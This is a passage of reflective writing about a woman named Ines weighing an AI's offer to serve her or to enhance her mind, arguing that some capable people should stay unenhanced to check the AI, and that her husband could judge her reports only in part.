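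Ines therefore has to trust the AI under either offer. If it serves her badly, she and her neighbours might still notice, because their minds are unchanged. But if it enhances her mind badly, the fault may be in the part of her that would have noticed. This is a reason to let others be enhanced first, and to keep some capable people unenhanced while they do so.

If the enhancement goes well, she could help those people by following the AI's reasoning further than they can and telling them what she finds. Her husband would have to decide whether to believe her. He couldn't check most of what she said, but he has known her for decades and could ask her about things that only the two of them remember. That would help him judge whether she was still the woman he married, but it would help him rather less in judging whether she was right about the AI.
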